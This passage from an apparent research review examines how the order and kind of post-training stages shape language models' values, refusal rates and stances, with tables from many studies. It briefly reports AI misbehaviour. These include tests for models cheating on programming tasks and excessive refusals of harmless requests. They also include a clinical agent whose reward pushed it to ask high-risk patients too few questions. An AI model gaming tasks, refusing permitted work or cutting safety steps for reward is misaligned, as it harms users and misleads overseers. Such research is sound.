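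Fernando and colleagues call this result suboptimal, which is true for a developer who wants to weight the two objectives equally. But every value of θ in this example is Pareto optimal, since any change improves one loss and worsens the other. The proof therefore shows that training in sequence can miss the intended balance, but not that the resulting model is worse on both objectives.

Their method, ALRIGHT, picks SFT or DPO at random for each step. For the same kind of simplified model, they prove that the gap from the best weighted loss shrinks at least as fast as a constant times log T/√T, where T is the number of steps. A second method, MAXRIGHT, measures how far each loss is from the best value that training on it alone can reach. It multiplies each distance by the desired weight for that objective and trains on the objective with the larger result.

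The experiments used human preferences for DPO and Alpaca-GPT4, a set of responses written by GPT-4, for SFT. On Pythia-1B, a small language model, training with DPO first left the model biased towards SFT, even when DPO ran for five epochs and SFT for one. When SFT came first, the models trained sequentially reached better DPO losses than those that alternated between the two objectives. Judged by loss, the objective trained last had the advantage in both orders.

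The results differed for the larger Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 Turbo judged how often each model's responses beat the ones people preferred in the data. The sequential models were trained with SFT first and DPO last.

| Method | Win rate with more SFT | Win rate with equal shares | Win rate with more DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Weighted sum of both losses | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
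| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

The sequential models did much worse on preference data even though preference training came last. The judge may partly explain this, because the SFT examples came from GPT-4 and a related model might favor their full, orderly style over the looser conversational style of the preference data. One sequential model, asked what goes in a tackle box, answered, "Lures for fish. And stuff." The win rates may therefore reflect how much of the SFT style each model kept, as well as how well it learned the preferences.

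Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differed much less, ranging from 72.7% to 73.2% for the sequential models and from 72.4% to 75.5% for the alternating ones. The alternating methods took about as long as sequential training, but the weighted sum took over 50% longer because each step had to process both kinds of data.

Alternating between objectives works only if the switches are frequent enough. To save time, MAXRIGHT can compare the two losses at intervals instead of at every step. With an interval of 1,000 steps on Pythia-1B, training oscillated between the objectives and missed the intended balance. Training in long alternating blocks is still training in stages, and the model's balance depends on when training stops.

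A developer who trains on all the objectives together also has to choose how to weight them. *MGDA-Decoupled* argues that fixed weights can systematically neglect objectives that are harder to optimize. It proposes looking for a step that improves all the objectives at once, while accounting for how quickly each is converging. The weights in a joint run are at least explicit, so a developer can record them and an outsider can ask about them.

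### Giving each objective its own directions

Some methods keep the stages separate but restrict what later stages can change. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets each new objective alter a layer only in directions that the previous objective barely used.

Training on harmlessness adds a matrix of changes, ΔW, to a layer's weights. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate directions and gives each one a strength. The strongest directions account for most of the resulting change in the layer's output. OrthAlign collects some of the weak output directions in a matrix Û and multiplies each helpfulness update by ÛÛᵀ, which removes the part of the update outside those directions. Helpfulness training can then change the layer's output only in directions where harmlessness training changed it little.

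The number of available directions affects the balance. OrthAlign estimates a safe number by strengthening some of the weak directions and checking how much the model's reward on harmlessness data falls. By default, it keeps at least two-thirds of the original reward. When Lin and colleagues set the number by hand, increasing it from 12 to 26 reduced the share of harmless replies from 93.8% to 81.3%. The helpfulness win rate stayed between about 64% and 66% with 14 or more directions.

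The method's theoretical guarantee holds only if the slope of the safety score lies entirely within the protected directions. A real network may meet this condition only approximately, and updates that are orthogonal in one layer can still interact through later layers.

Lin and colleagues tested both orders on a Llama 3 model. They measured harmlessness as the share of harmless replies to dangerous requests, and helpfulness as a win rate on general questions.

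| Training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness first | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness first | 92.7% | 61.9% |

The balance between the two scores moved clearly towards the last objective. Putting helpfulness last raised its win rate by 9.3 points and lowered the share of harmless replies by 4.6 points. The helpfulness gap is more than a fifth of the difference between training on helpfulness alone and training on harmlessness alone. The paper concludes that the method is robust to training order because the average of the two scores is similar in both orders, at 79.6 and 77.3. But that average treats a point of either score as equally valuable, and developers might disagree about that.

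The size of the shift is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives a helpfulness win rate of 69.9% for what appears to be the same harmlessness-first setup, and Lin and colleagues report no repeat runs for the order test. It is also unclear whether order matters less with OrthAlign than with plain DPO, because the paper prints identical scores for the two orders of plain DPO but different averages, 64.4 and 68.7. Only 68.7 matches the scores, so the row with 64.4 probably contains an error.

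### Counting the first objective again

Lou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), use a different kind of restriction. Their second stage maximizes the new objective's reward while keeping the first objective's reward above a threshold. It also limits how far the policy moves from the first-stage model. The ideal solution is

π₂(y) = π₁(y) · exp( [α · R₁(y) + R₂(y)] / β ) / Z

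where R₁ and R₂ are the two rewards, π₁ is the first-stage model and α sets how strongly the second stage protects the first objective. In practice, the method needs no separate reward model. It infers R₁ from how the first stage changed the probabilities of responses.

Unlike in plain DPO, the loss for each pair in the second data set depends on whether the preferred response is also better under the first objective. Training pushes harder towards that response if it is, and less hard if the other response is better.

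The protection also makes order matter where it otherwise would not. The first stage already multiplied each response's probability by exp(R₁/β), so after both stages the first reward has a total weight of 1 + α and the second has a weight of 1. In the earlier household cleaners example, both orders gave the full answer a probability of 0.48 and the warning 0.43. With α = 0.1, the value Lou and colleagues used, the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.41 if helpfulness comes first, and 0.45 and 0.46 if harmlessness does. The more likely response is now the one favored by whichever objective came first.

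They compared this method with sequential DPO on Llama 2 models, training for helpfulness first and harmlessness second. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the protected model's response to be better.

| Model size | Helpfulness, HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval | Harmlessness, HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 81.5% | 78.0% | 41.9% | 40.5% |
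| 13 billion parameters | 81.5% | 81.5% | 57.5% | 54.3% |

For the smaller model, the restriction preserved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, so it mainly changed the balance between them. The larger model did better on both. Lou and colleagues fixed α in advance, which does not guarantee that the first objective stays above any particular threshold.

### Why developers train in stages

Researchers give mostly practical reasons for training in sequence. Bhandari and colleagues point out that new preference data often arrive after a model has already been trained, and that retraining from scratch would be expensive. Fernando and colleagues add that SFT and DPO use different data formats and loss functions, which makes combining them in every step expensive.

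On the original PKU-SafeRLHF data, Lou and colleagues trained for harmlessness first and helpfulness second. They then created a harder version with contradictions, such as harmless but unhelpful refusals, and reversed the order "to prevent overfitting on harmlessness."

They put harmlessness last in order to limit it. The last objective often has the advantage, but their second stage protects whatever the first stage learned, so training helpfulness first should limit unhelpful refusals once harmlessness training begins. They did not compare the two orders on the same data, so this is an explanation of their choice, not evidence that it worked.

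All of these are reasonable engineering decisions, but each can affect the balance among values. A developer might choose an order to save computing time or avoid overfitting and only later discover that it also made the model more cautious.

### One policy, a switch or constant change

Two models can reach similar scores in different ways. When training alternates between objectives, the result may depend on whether one way of responding can satisfy both, and on whether the model can identify from a prompt which objective applies.

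If two objectives reward similar behavior, a single general policy can do well on both, so the order of training should have little effect on the balance between them. Instruction following and honesty in UltraFeedback seem to be such a case, because training on either improved both.

If two objectives conflict but apply to prompts the model can tell apart, the model could learn to switch between them. For example, it might give full answers to cooking questions and refuse questions about explosives. This is often what a developer wants, and both behaviors could survive whichever objective is trained first. But the model might switch on the wrong cue. If all the safety training uses short chat conversations and all the helpfulness training uses long coding tasks, the model might be cautious in chat and careless in coding, and a safety test in chat would miss the problem.

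If the objectives conflict and the prompts don't show which one applies, each block of training may partly undo the previous one. The balance then keeps changing, so the final balance depends on when training stops. The swings in MAXRIGHT with rare comparisons resemble this, although they could also occur in a model that was slowly learning to switch.

Experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, give this account some support. Researchers trained the networks to solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt, while changing the set of problems over time. Some networks learned a general method that worked for old and new problems. Others kept updating a method specialized for the latest set, which was more likely when the set changed slowly. The experiments did not involve values, and researchers do not yet know exactly what determines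 which outcome occurs.

The HH-RLHF results suggest that a model does not automatically learn to switch cleanly between objectives. The dataset's two halves share almost no prompts, so a model could often guess from a prompt's topic which objective applies. Even so, after both stages the helpfulness margin was only 0.23 to 0.28, compared with 0.73 after helpfulness training alone. A model that had learned to keep the two objectives separate should have retained more of that gain. A direct test would be to give a model the same request in different settings, such as a chat and a coding task, and check whether its caution changes.

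## Which post-training stage sets a model's values?

The experiments that swapped two objectives mostly used DPO for both stages, but real post-training usually changes method after SFT. A model's values could therefore come mainly from the first stage or from the last. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT generally establishes values and later preference training rarely changes them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that only some later stages can completely reverse a preference.

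### Stances shift early in SFT

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models, meaning pretrained networks with no post-training. Two were from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a smaller set of machine-written instructions and responses. They put their 550 questions to checkpoints saved during fine-tuning.

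They measured drift magnitude, the change in the average probability of a stance (support, neutral or oppose) between the start and end of a stage. They also measured drift time, the fraction of the stage's steps the model takes to come within the margin of error of the highest or lowest probability it reaches.

On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the data. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive, although neither data set was meant to teach political views. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals by ChatGPT and 38% were balanced answers.

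Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF with three methods: DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and SimPO. PPO is reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference policy, and its training signal weakens once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

Stances mostly stayed where SFT had left them, though the paper slightly understates the drift by calling it "minimal". SimPO on UltraFeedback raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than SFT on Alpaca had, and support for climate action by 0.27.

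They suggest this happens because the chosen and rejected responses in these data sets hardly differ in values. If both responses to a question about immigration are neutral and the chosen one is only better organized, training on that pair should do little to change the model's stance. They estimated the stance of each response and found that the two responses in most pairs were close.

### Preference data with a clear disagreement

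To test this explanation, they had a Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained models to prefer the supporting responses or, in a separate run, the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the rewarded stance changed for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | Oppose: PPO | Oppose: DPO | Oppose: SimPO | Support: PPO | Support: DPO | Support: SimPO |
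|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Climate action | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Immigration | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Death penalty | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |

DPO made a mostly neutral model nearly always oppose or nearly always support abortion, depending on which responses the data favored, so SFT had clearly not fixed the model's stance on the issue.

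Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between the methods to the methods' objectives. PPO's KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and SimPO stops moving the model early. But they trained with DPO at 20 times the learning rate of the other two, which could account for much of the difference.

PPO sometimes had a larger effect than DPO. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policy by 0.54, compared with 0.26 and 0.31 for DPO. The paper reports the same drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, probably by mistake, so it is unclear which model these figures describe. If they are correct for either model, the ranking of methods depends on the SFT data.

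Public preference data does contain pairs that can shift a model's values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six public collections, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs in which one response clearly fits a given value better. For each of 49 values, they trained models with DPO on 4,000 such pairs, which consistently moved the models towards that value. In the full collections, these pairs probably have little effect, because they are too small a share of the data or favour opposing directions too evenly. The experiment doesn't test whether DPO can overturn earlier training, because the preceding SFT stage used data filtered to be neutral on those values.

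### Mixed opinions on five training paths

The synthetic pairs always favored one side. Liu, Xu and colleagues varied how one-sided the data were. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

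Liu and colleagues trained on half of the questions, each reworded 25 ways. For each pair of groups, they made eleven training sets, raising the share of examples that had one group's answer as the target from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. In SFT, the target was the response to imitate, and in DPO it was the preferred response. In GRPO, each time a prompt came up, the program drew one group's answer at random in these proportions and rewarded any of the model's eight responses that matched it.

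All five paths began with SFT, because the base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions. The paths were SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every stage before the last used evenly split data, so the last stage usually started from a model with no strong preference.

The agreement score is the percentage of answers that match the first group's, out of all answers that match either group's. The amplification score is how much further the agreement score is from 50% than the first group's share of the training mixture, on the same side of 50%. A Llama model trained with SFT on 60% Democratic answers had an agreement score of 72% with Democrats, so its amplification score was 12 points.

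The table shows the published scores, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs of groups and the uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. The highest possible average is 25.

| Path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 |

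Running GRPO after DPO produced less amplification than the reverse order in eight of the nine combinations of model and groups. Llama needed 60% Democratic examples to reach about 75% agreement with Democrats when DPO came last, and 80% when GRPO came last.

This is one of the few order effects that researchers can compare with the variation from retraining alone, because Liu and colleagues ran every path on the party questions with three random seeds. The two orders differed by 17.1 points for Llama and 11.5 for Qwen, while the standard deviation across seeds at a given mixture was typically about 2 to 3 points. For OLMo, the orders differed by only 4.1 points and the standard deviation reached 8.7 when DPO came last, so chance could explain the difference.

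### Why GRPO does less after DPO

GRPO learns nothing about which option to choose when all the model's responses to a prompt choose the same one. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.95, all eight of its responses will pick that option about two thirds of the time. If the two leading options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, all eight will agree less than 2% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which no response ever earns a reward and reinforcement learning makes no progress.

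DPO tends to produce such confident models. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0, where all options are equally likely, to 1, where the model is certain. With evenly split data, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone and about 0.7 after SFT and DPO. They suggest that high confidence leaves a later GRPO stage with too little variety to learn from. DPO doesn't depend on sampling from the model, so it remains effective after GRPO.

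Some of the signal remains on the path ending in GRPO. Its small positive amplification scores mean that the model's answers roughly followed the data, because a model that stayed at 50% agreement whatever the final mixture would have an average amplification of −25 points.

These rankings depend partly on how the score treats uncertainty. A model that gave two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would match a 60/40 mixture exactly, but would be scored as choosing the majority's answer every time if only its top answer counted. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, amplification persisted but fell on every path, most of all for SFT. Letting the models reason before answering also reduced amplification.

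It is even less certain what the models learned. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too, so more Democratic training produced more Republican answers. The models had apparently learned to favor certain option numbers. On questions absent from training, their answers also usually leaned less to one side than the training data did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training stages combine than about political values.

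### Undoing an existing preference

Liu and colleagues next gave models a preference and tried to remove it. In the first SFT stage, Llama saw either only Republican answers or only Democratic ones. The table below shows which shares of Democratic answers in the second stage left it favoring Republicans, favoring Democrats, or neutral (an agreement score between 40% and 60%) on the party questions it had trained on.

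| First stage | Second stage | Ends Republican | Ends neutral | Ends Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Republican | SFT | 0–40% | 50% | 60–100% |
| All Republican | DPO | 0–60% | 70% | 80–100% |
| All Republican | GRPO | 0–100% | Never | Never |
| All Democratic | SFT | 0–40% | 50% | 60–100% |
| All Democratic | DPO | 0–30% | Never | 40–100% |
| All Democratic | GRPO | Never | 0–20% | 30–100% |

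A second SFT stage gave the same result from either starting point. DPO on evenly split data preserved the original preference, and reversing it required a clear majority of opposing examples. GRPO never moved the Republican model out of its category, even with 100% Democratic targets.

The experiment also used less extreme starting points, eleven for each model. A second SFT stage could restore balance from all of them. A second stage of DPO or GRPO could restore it from at least nine of the eleven, given the right mixture. Paths that used both DPO and GRPO, with the earlier stages all trained on the same skewed mixture, failed more often.

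| Model | Starts that never reached balance: DPO, then GRPO | Starts that never reached balance: GRPO, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

For OLMo, the order of the last two stages decided whether a developer could correct most of the skewed models. For Qwen, the order that worked better for OLMo was slightly worse. DPO then GRPO amplified new data least, but in Llama it was also the path on which the starting preference had the strongest influence. A developer who chose it to avoid exaggerating an imbalance in new data would have more trouble correcting one the model already had.

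### Do fixed targets and relative shifts explain this?

The earlier distinction between fixed-target and relative objectives fits much of this pattern, though this is an inference from the training formulas that Liu and colleagues did not test directly.

Suppose a question has two answers, and the Democratic one is the target in a share p of the examples. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of exactly p, wherever it started. DPO's loss is lowest when the stage has multiplied the odds of the Democratic answer by

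(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With evenly split data, this factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. Data that are 60% Democratic multiply the odds by about 58, and data that are 70% Democratic by about 4,800.

Suppose, for illustration, that a Republican model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.001. The first factor raises it to about 5% and the second to about 83%, so the model's top answer would change between 60% and 70%, close to where the real model's did. The formula also explains why DPO amplifies so strongly from a neutral start, since a factor of 58 turns even odds into a 98% preference.

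GRPO, which had no KL penalty in these runs, fits neither type. Its average reward is highest when the model always gives the more common target, so in principle it has a fixed target at one extreme. But the Republican model's first stage had probably made Democratic answers too rare for GRPO to reward, as in the earlier example where a response disappears between stages.

Two observations complicate the account of DPO. First, the model's confidence rose after training on evenly split data, which should have left it unchanged, possibly because 25 rewordings of a question cannot split evenly. A 13–12 split would multiply the odds of the majority answer by 2.2 at the optimum. The majority answer would differ between questions, so the model could become surer of each answer while its answers stayed balanced on average. Second, Bhatia and colleagues found that a larger β produced bigger shifts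 in stance, while the formula predicts smaller ones, so their runs must have been some way from the optimum.

The learning rate is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues used a rate 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO, so DPO might have preserved the old preference only because it took smaller steps. Running DPO for much longer on evenly split data would help separate the two explanations. A skewed model should stay skewed if DPO shifts it relative to its starting point, but the preference should keep fading if DPO was moving the model slowly towards a fixed balance.

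### The same preference with a different history

Two models can favor the same party and still differ in how easily someone can change their answers. Liu and colleagues tested 297 checkpoints of each model with five interventions. One prompt attributed the opposing answer to most people or researchers, and another told the model to ignore the question and give that answer. The third intervention added a vector to the model's activations to steer it towards the other party. The fourth removed half of the final stage's parameter update, and the fifth fine-tuned the model on 40 opposing examples.

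The flip rate is the share of a model's answers matching its favored party that switch to the other party's answer. These are the rates for Llama models that ended up favoring Democrats after three stages:

| Preference after the first stage | Endorsement in prompt | Instruction to override | Activation steering | Half of last update removed | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2% | 11% | 7% | 6% | 28% |
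| Neutral | 14% | 54% | 37% | 8% | 41% |
| Republican | 5% | 6% | 7% | 57% | 83% |

Models that started neutral were the easiest to sway with a prompt. Those that started Republican resisted prompts but reverted easily when their parameters changed. Prompts and parameter changes had similar effects on Qwen and OLMo, while the effects of activation steering varied between models.

Some of this follows from the experiment's design. If the last stage turned a Republican model into a Democratic one, removing half of that stage should bring some of the Republican answers back. The groups are also broad. Any agreement score above 60% counts as Democratic, so the models in different rows may not have been equally Democratic to begin with. The result for the 40 examples is stronger evidence. These examples came from questions outside the test set, and they flipped 83% of the answers in models whose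 first stage had been Republican. The later stages had changed those models' answers but left them easy to change back.

### First stage or last

Neither study supports a general rule that the first stage fixes a model's values. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, values persisted under standard preference data, which did little to oppose them. When the later data opposed them more strongly, DPO changed stances by as much as 0.90. The first stage came closest to fixing values in the fully Republican model, whose preference GRPO failed to reverse, but a second round of SFT could still reverse it.

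Both studies put SFT first, so it's hard to separate the effect of being first from the effect of SFT itself. The most useful evidence is Liu and colleagues' second SFT stage, which came last and overrode the model's earlier preferences. This suggests that SFT sets a model's preferences, regardless of its place in the sequence, because of how it trains, including its high learning rate.

Evidence from Google's Gemini models also favors SFT, though it has the same limitation. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind applied Gemini's SFT data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on tests of unsafe responses, excessive refusals, moral dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers did not extend the claim to other model families. Readers of the post objected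 that Google DeepMind's later safety training might be weak, and that the comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. Pretraining could matter a great deal. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), it affected scores on value tests far more than the share of safety examples in SFT did.

A later stage can also unintentionally erode a value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) trained a model to handle requests for medication refills. SFT taught it to ask enough questions to handle high-risk patients safely, but it asked low-risk patients too many. GRPO then made the model ask less, which raised the average reward but lowered the score on high-risk cases from +0.195 to −0.007 by an early checkpoint. A variant that gave credit to individual steps maintained that score at first, then lost it as training continued. The reward favored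 efficiency strongly enough to override the SFT stage, and the average reward did not show the loss on high-risk cases.

The size of such side effects depends on how long the stage lasts and whether training limits the model's drift from its starting point. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on school mathematics problems and measured how often it endorsed statements typical of manipulative or callous personalities. Clear changes appeared only in the longest runs, of 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, and there was almost no change when training included a KL penalty.

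A trait that researchers can trace to SFT may still be hard to remove at that stage. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up from the same team, reports that deleting the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

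## How much does the starting checkpoint decide?

Even when SFT makes two models behave alike, the next training stage may change one more than the other if they started SFT from different checkpoints. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested this in *Similar Models Learn Differently* by changing only the last part of pretraining.

### Six endings to the same pretraining

They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They made six branches from it and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. Two sources were general web text with different filters. The others were mathematical web text, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI systems should behave, and safety text, which presented harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. Every branch then went through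 the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback.

After SFT, the main web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. Their scores for instruction following and general capability also differed by only about a point. DPO then reduced refusals by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. The table shows this drop in refusals, in percentage points, for three sets of harmful requests, and includes a branch that skipped the extra 500 million tokens.

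| Test | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Each figure averages three runs of SFT and DPO, and the average gap of 8.2 points between the web and safety branches is far larger than the variation among those runs. But Lu and colleagues apparently trained each branch on its extra text only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary if that step were repeated. The branches also differed slightly after SFT. A joint test of all six gives an F statistic of 3.3, just above the usual 5% threshold of 3.1 for eighteen runs. After DPO the statistic is 16.4, so the branches did move much further apart.

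The kind of text mattered. Mathematics and the second kind of web text gave no protection. The writing about AI behavior contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, yet it helped on two tests and hurt on the third. Synthetic educational text helped a lot on XSTest but little on AdvBench. Lu and colleagues suspect that refusals last longer when the model has learned them together with reasons, but their only evidence is a correlation between the texts' content and the branches' behavior.

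In a check with one seed, DPO changed the parameters of the web and safety branches by almost the same amount, so the safety branch did not keep its refusals simply by changing less. The earlier linear model with three parameters suggests how similar models could diverge, because two versions of it satisfied both objectives exactly but differed in a parameter that neither objective fixed. Similarly, SFT may bring two branches to the same refusal rate but leave differences that appear only after further training.

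### The same texts in the opposite order

To test whether the safety text had to come last, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches, each on 500 million tokens of the safety text and 500 million of the second kind of web text. The table shows how many points of refusal each branch lost during DPO.

| Test | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
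| XSTest, unsafe requests | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The averages are 20.9 and 35.9 points. With safety text first, the model lost about as much refusal as the branches trained without any safety text. Both orders used the same data and started from the same checkpoint, so this is a much cleaner comparison than most experiments on order. The result also fits the earlier account of fixed targets. The next-token targets in a given text are the same whatever model the training starts from, so later text can overwrite what the model learned from earlier text.

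The difference between the web and safety branches also appeared when GRPO replaced DPO. Lu and colleagues rewarded both branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both learned it about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, eroded refusal less, and the gap between the branches was smaller, at 2.3 points. In a different model, Pythia-1B, the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch 10.5, though those branches were less closely matched after SFT.

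### Refusals of harmless requests

The safety branch also kept more of its refusals of requests it should have answered. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe or borderline requests that look alarming, its refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web branch's, compared with 11.3 points less on openly toxic requests. It had therefore kept a general tendency to refuse, without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A classifier that scored the responses for harmfulness found at most a weak difference between the branches. The safety branch also scored 0.9 points lower on average across four capability tests.

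The experiment provides limited evidence about values. Besides refusals, Lu and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but the branches ranked differently depending on the scoring method. Tests of broader opinions and personality showed no consistent pattern. They conclude that the last part of pretraining affected how easily the model lost its refusals, and do not claim a wider change in values.

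### Much less effect after longer pretraining

The protection almost disappeared when the same 500 million tokens followed a longer period of pretraining. The table shows how much less refusal the safety branch lost than the web branch. (The first figure is slightly higher than the 8.2 points above because this test kept prompts that overlapped with the safety text.)

| Tokens before the final text | Final text as a share of earlier training | Protection in points |
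|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4,001 billion | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

Even the middle figure is uncertain, because its standard deviation across seeds is 4.5 points. After 4 trillion tokens, the safety branch finished DPO with 80.7% refusals on XSTest and the web branch with 84.7%. Both refused nearly every AdvBench prompt, so there was little erosion left to prevent on that test.

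Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of final text relative to earlier pretraining. When they kept the 49-billion-token checkpoint and used less final text, 50 million tokens still gave clear protection and 5 million gave almost none. But 50 million tokens after 49 billion is about the same ratio as 500 million after 504 billion, where the result was unclear. The length of earlier pretraining may therefore matter in some way that the ratio doesn't capture.

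For large models, this makes it unlikely that a few hundred million tokens at the end of pretraining would have much effect of this kind. If the ratio matters, 1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main phase would be 59 billion. Developers do train on selected data in separate late phases, so a share of that size is possible, but it would be a large, deliberate part of training. Every model in the study had about 1 billion parameters, so nobody has shown that the ratio works the same way in models with hundreds of billions.

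### Learning something early makes it last

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found a related effect with ordinary knowledge. In one experiment, they pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on web text, trained it on text about music until it stopped improving, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. In some runs they also mixed part of the music text into pretraining. This barely changed how well the model predicted music text before the chemistry stage, but it reduced how much the model forgot afterwards.

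Those runs used more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues also fixed the total and divided it between pretraining and the later music stage. Keeping all of it for the music stage gave the best result immediately after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave the best result after the chemistry stage. Early exposure also improved the trade-off between old and new skills when they replaced the music text with instruction data, and when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model.

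They explain this with a simple network that multiplies two layers of weights. Suppose its response to some feature of music is the product a·b, the correct value is 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradient for a is (ab − 1)·b, and the gradient for b is (ab − 1)·a. If pretraining leaves both a and b at zero, both gradients are zero and later training on music can never use this feature. Music training then has to change features that other subjects share, and chemistry training changes those again. If pretraining includes a little music, a and b move away from zero, and music training can then move ab toward 1. Chemistry training doesn't change this feature because chemistry text doesn't activate it.

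Real networks rarely have weights at exactly zero. Feng and colleagues measured loss on text and did not test DPO or reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether early exposure would protect a value from those stages.

Mixing music into pretraining helped, but Lu and colleagues' safety text helped only when it came last. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on mathematics, models were safest when safety data had entered pretraining either at the start or about 20% of the way through, depending on how the model chose its words when responding. These findings may be compatible. In Lu and colleagues' test, the model that saw safety text first then trained on 500 million tokens without any. If safety data entered early and continued throughout pretraining, the model would also see it at the end.

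### Describing values before training them

Some developers add a stage between pretraining and SFT, called midtraining, in which the model learns from documents about how it should behave. In model spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, the documents discuss the developer's written specification of the model's behavior and are meant to influence what the model learns from later examples. An example may show the model declining a request without explaining why, and the documents supply a reason that could also apply in other situations.

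Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that midtraining can affect how models generalize, but they find the effect fragile. They invented a world in which an AI assigns each trading voyage to one of several competing crews. One set of midtraining documents described AIs that follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and another described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. After midtraining and general instruction training, the models learned from 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the principles led to different choices.

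| Midtraining documents | Final examples | Choices that follow the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favor the cheapest crew | 13% |
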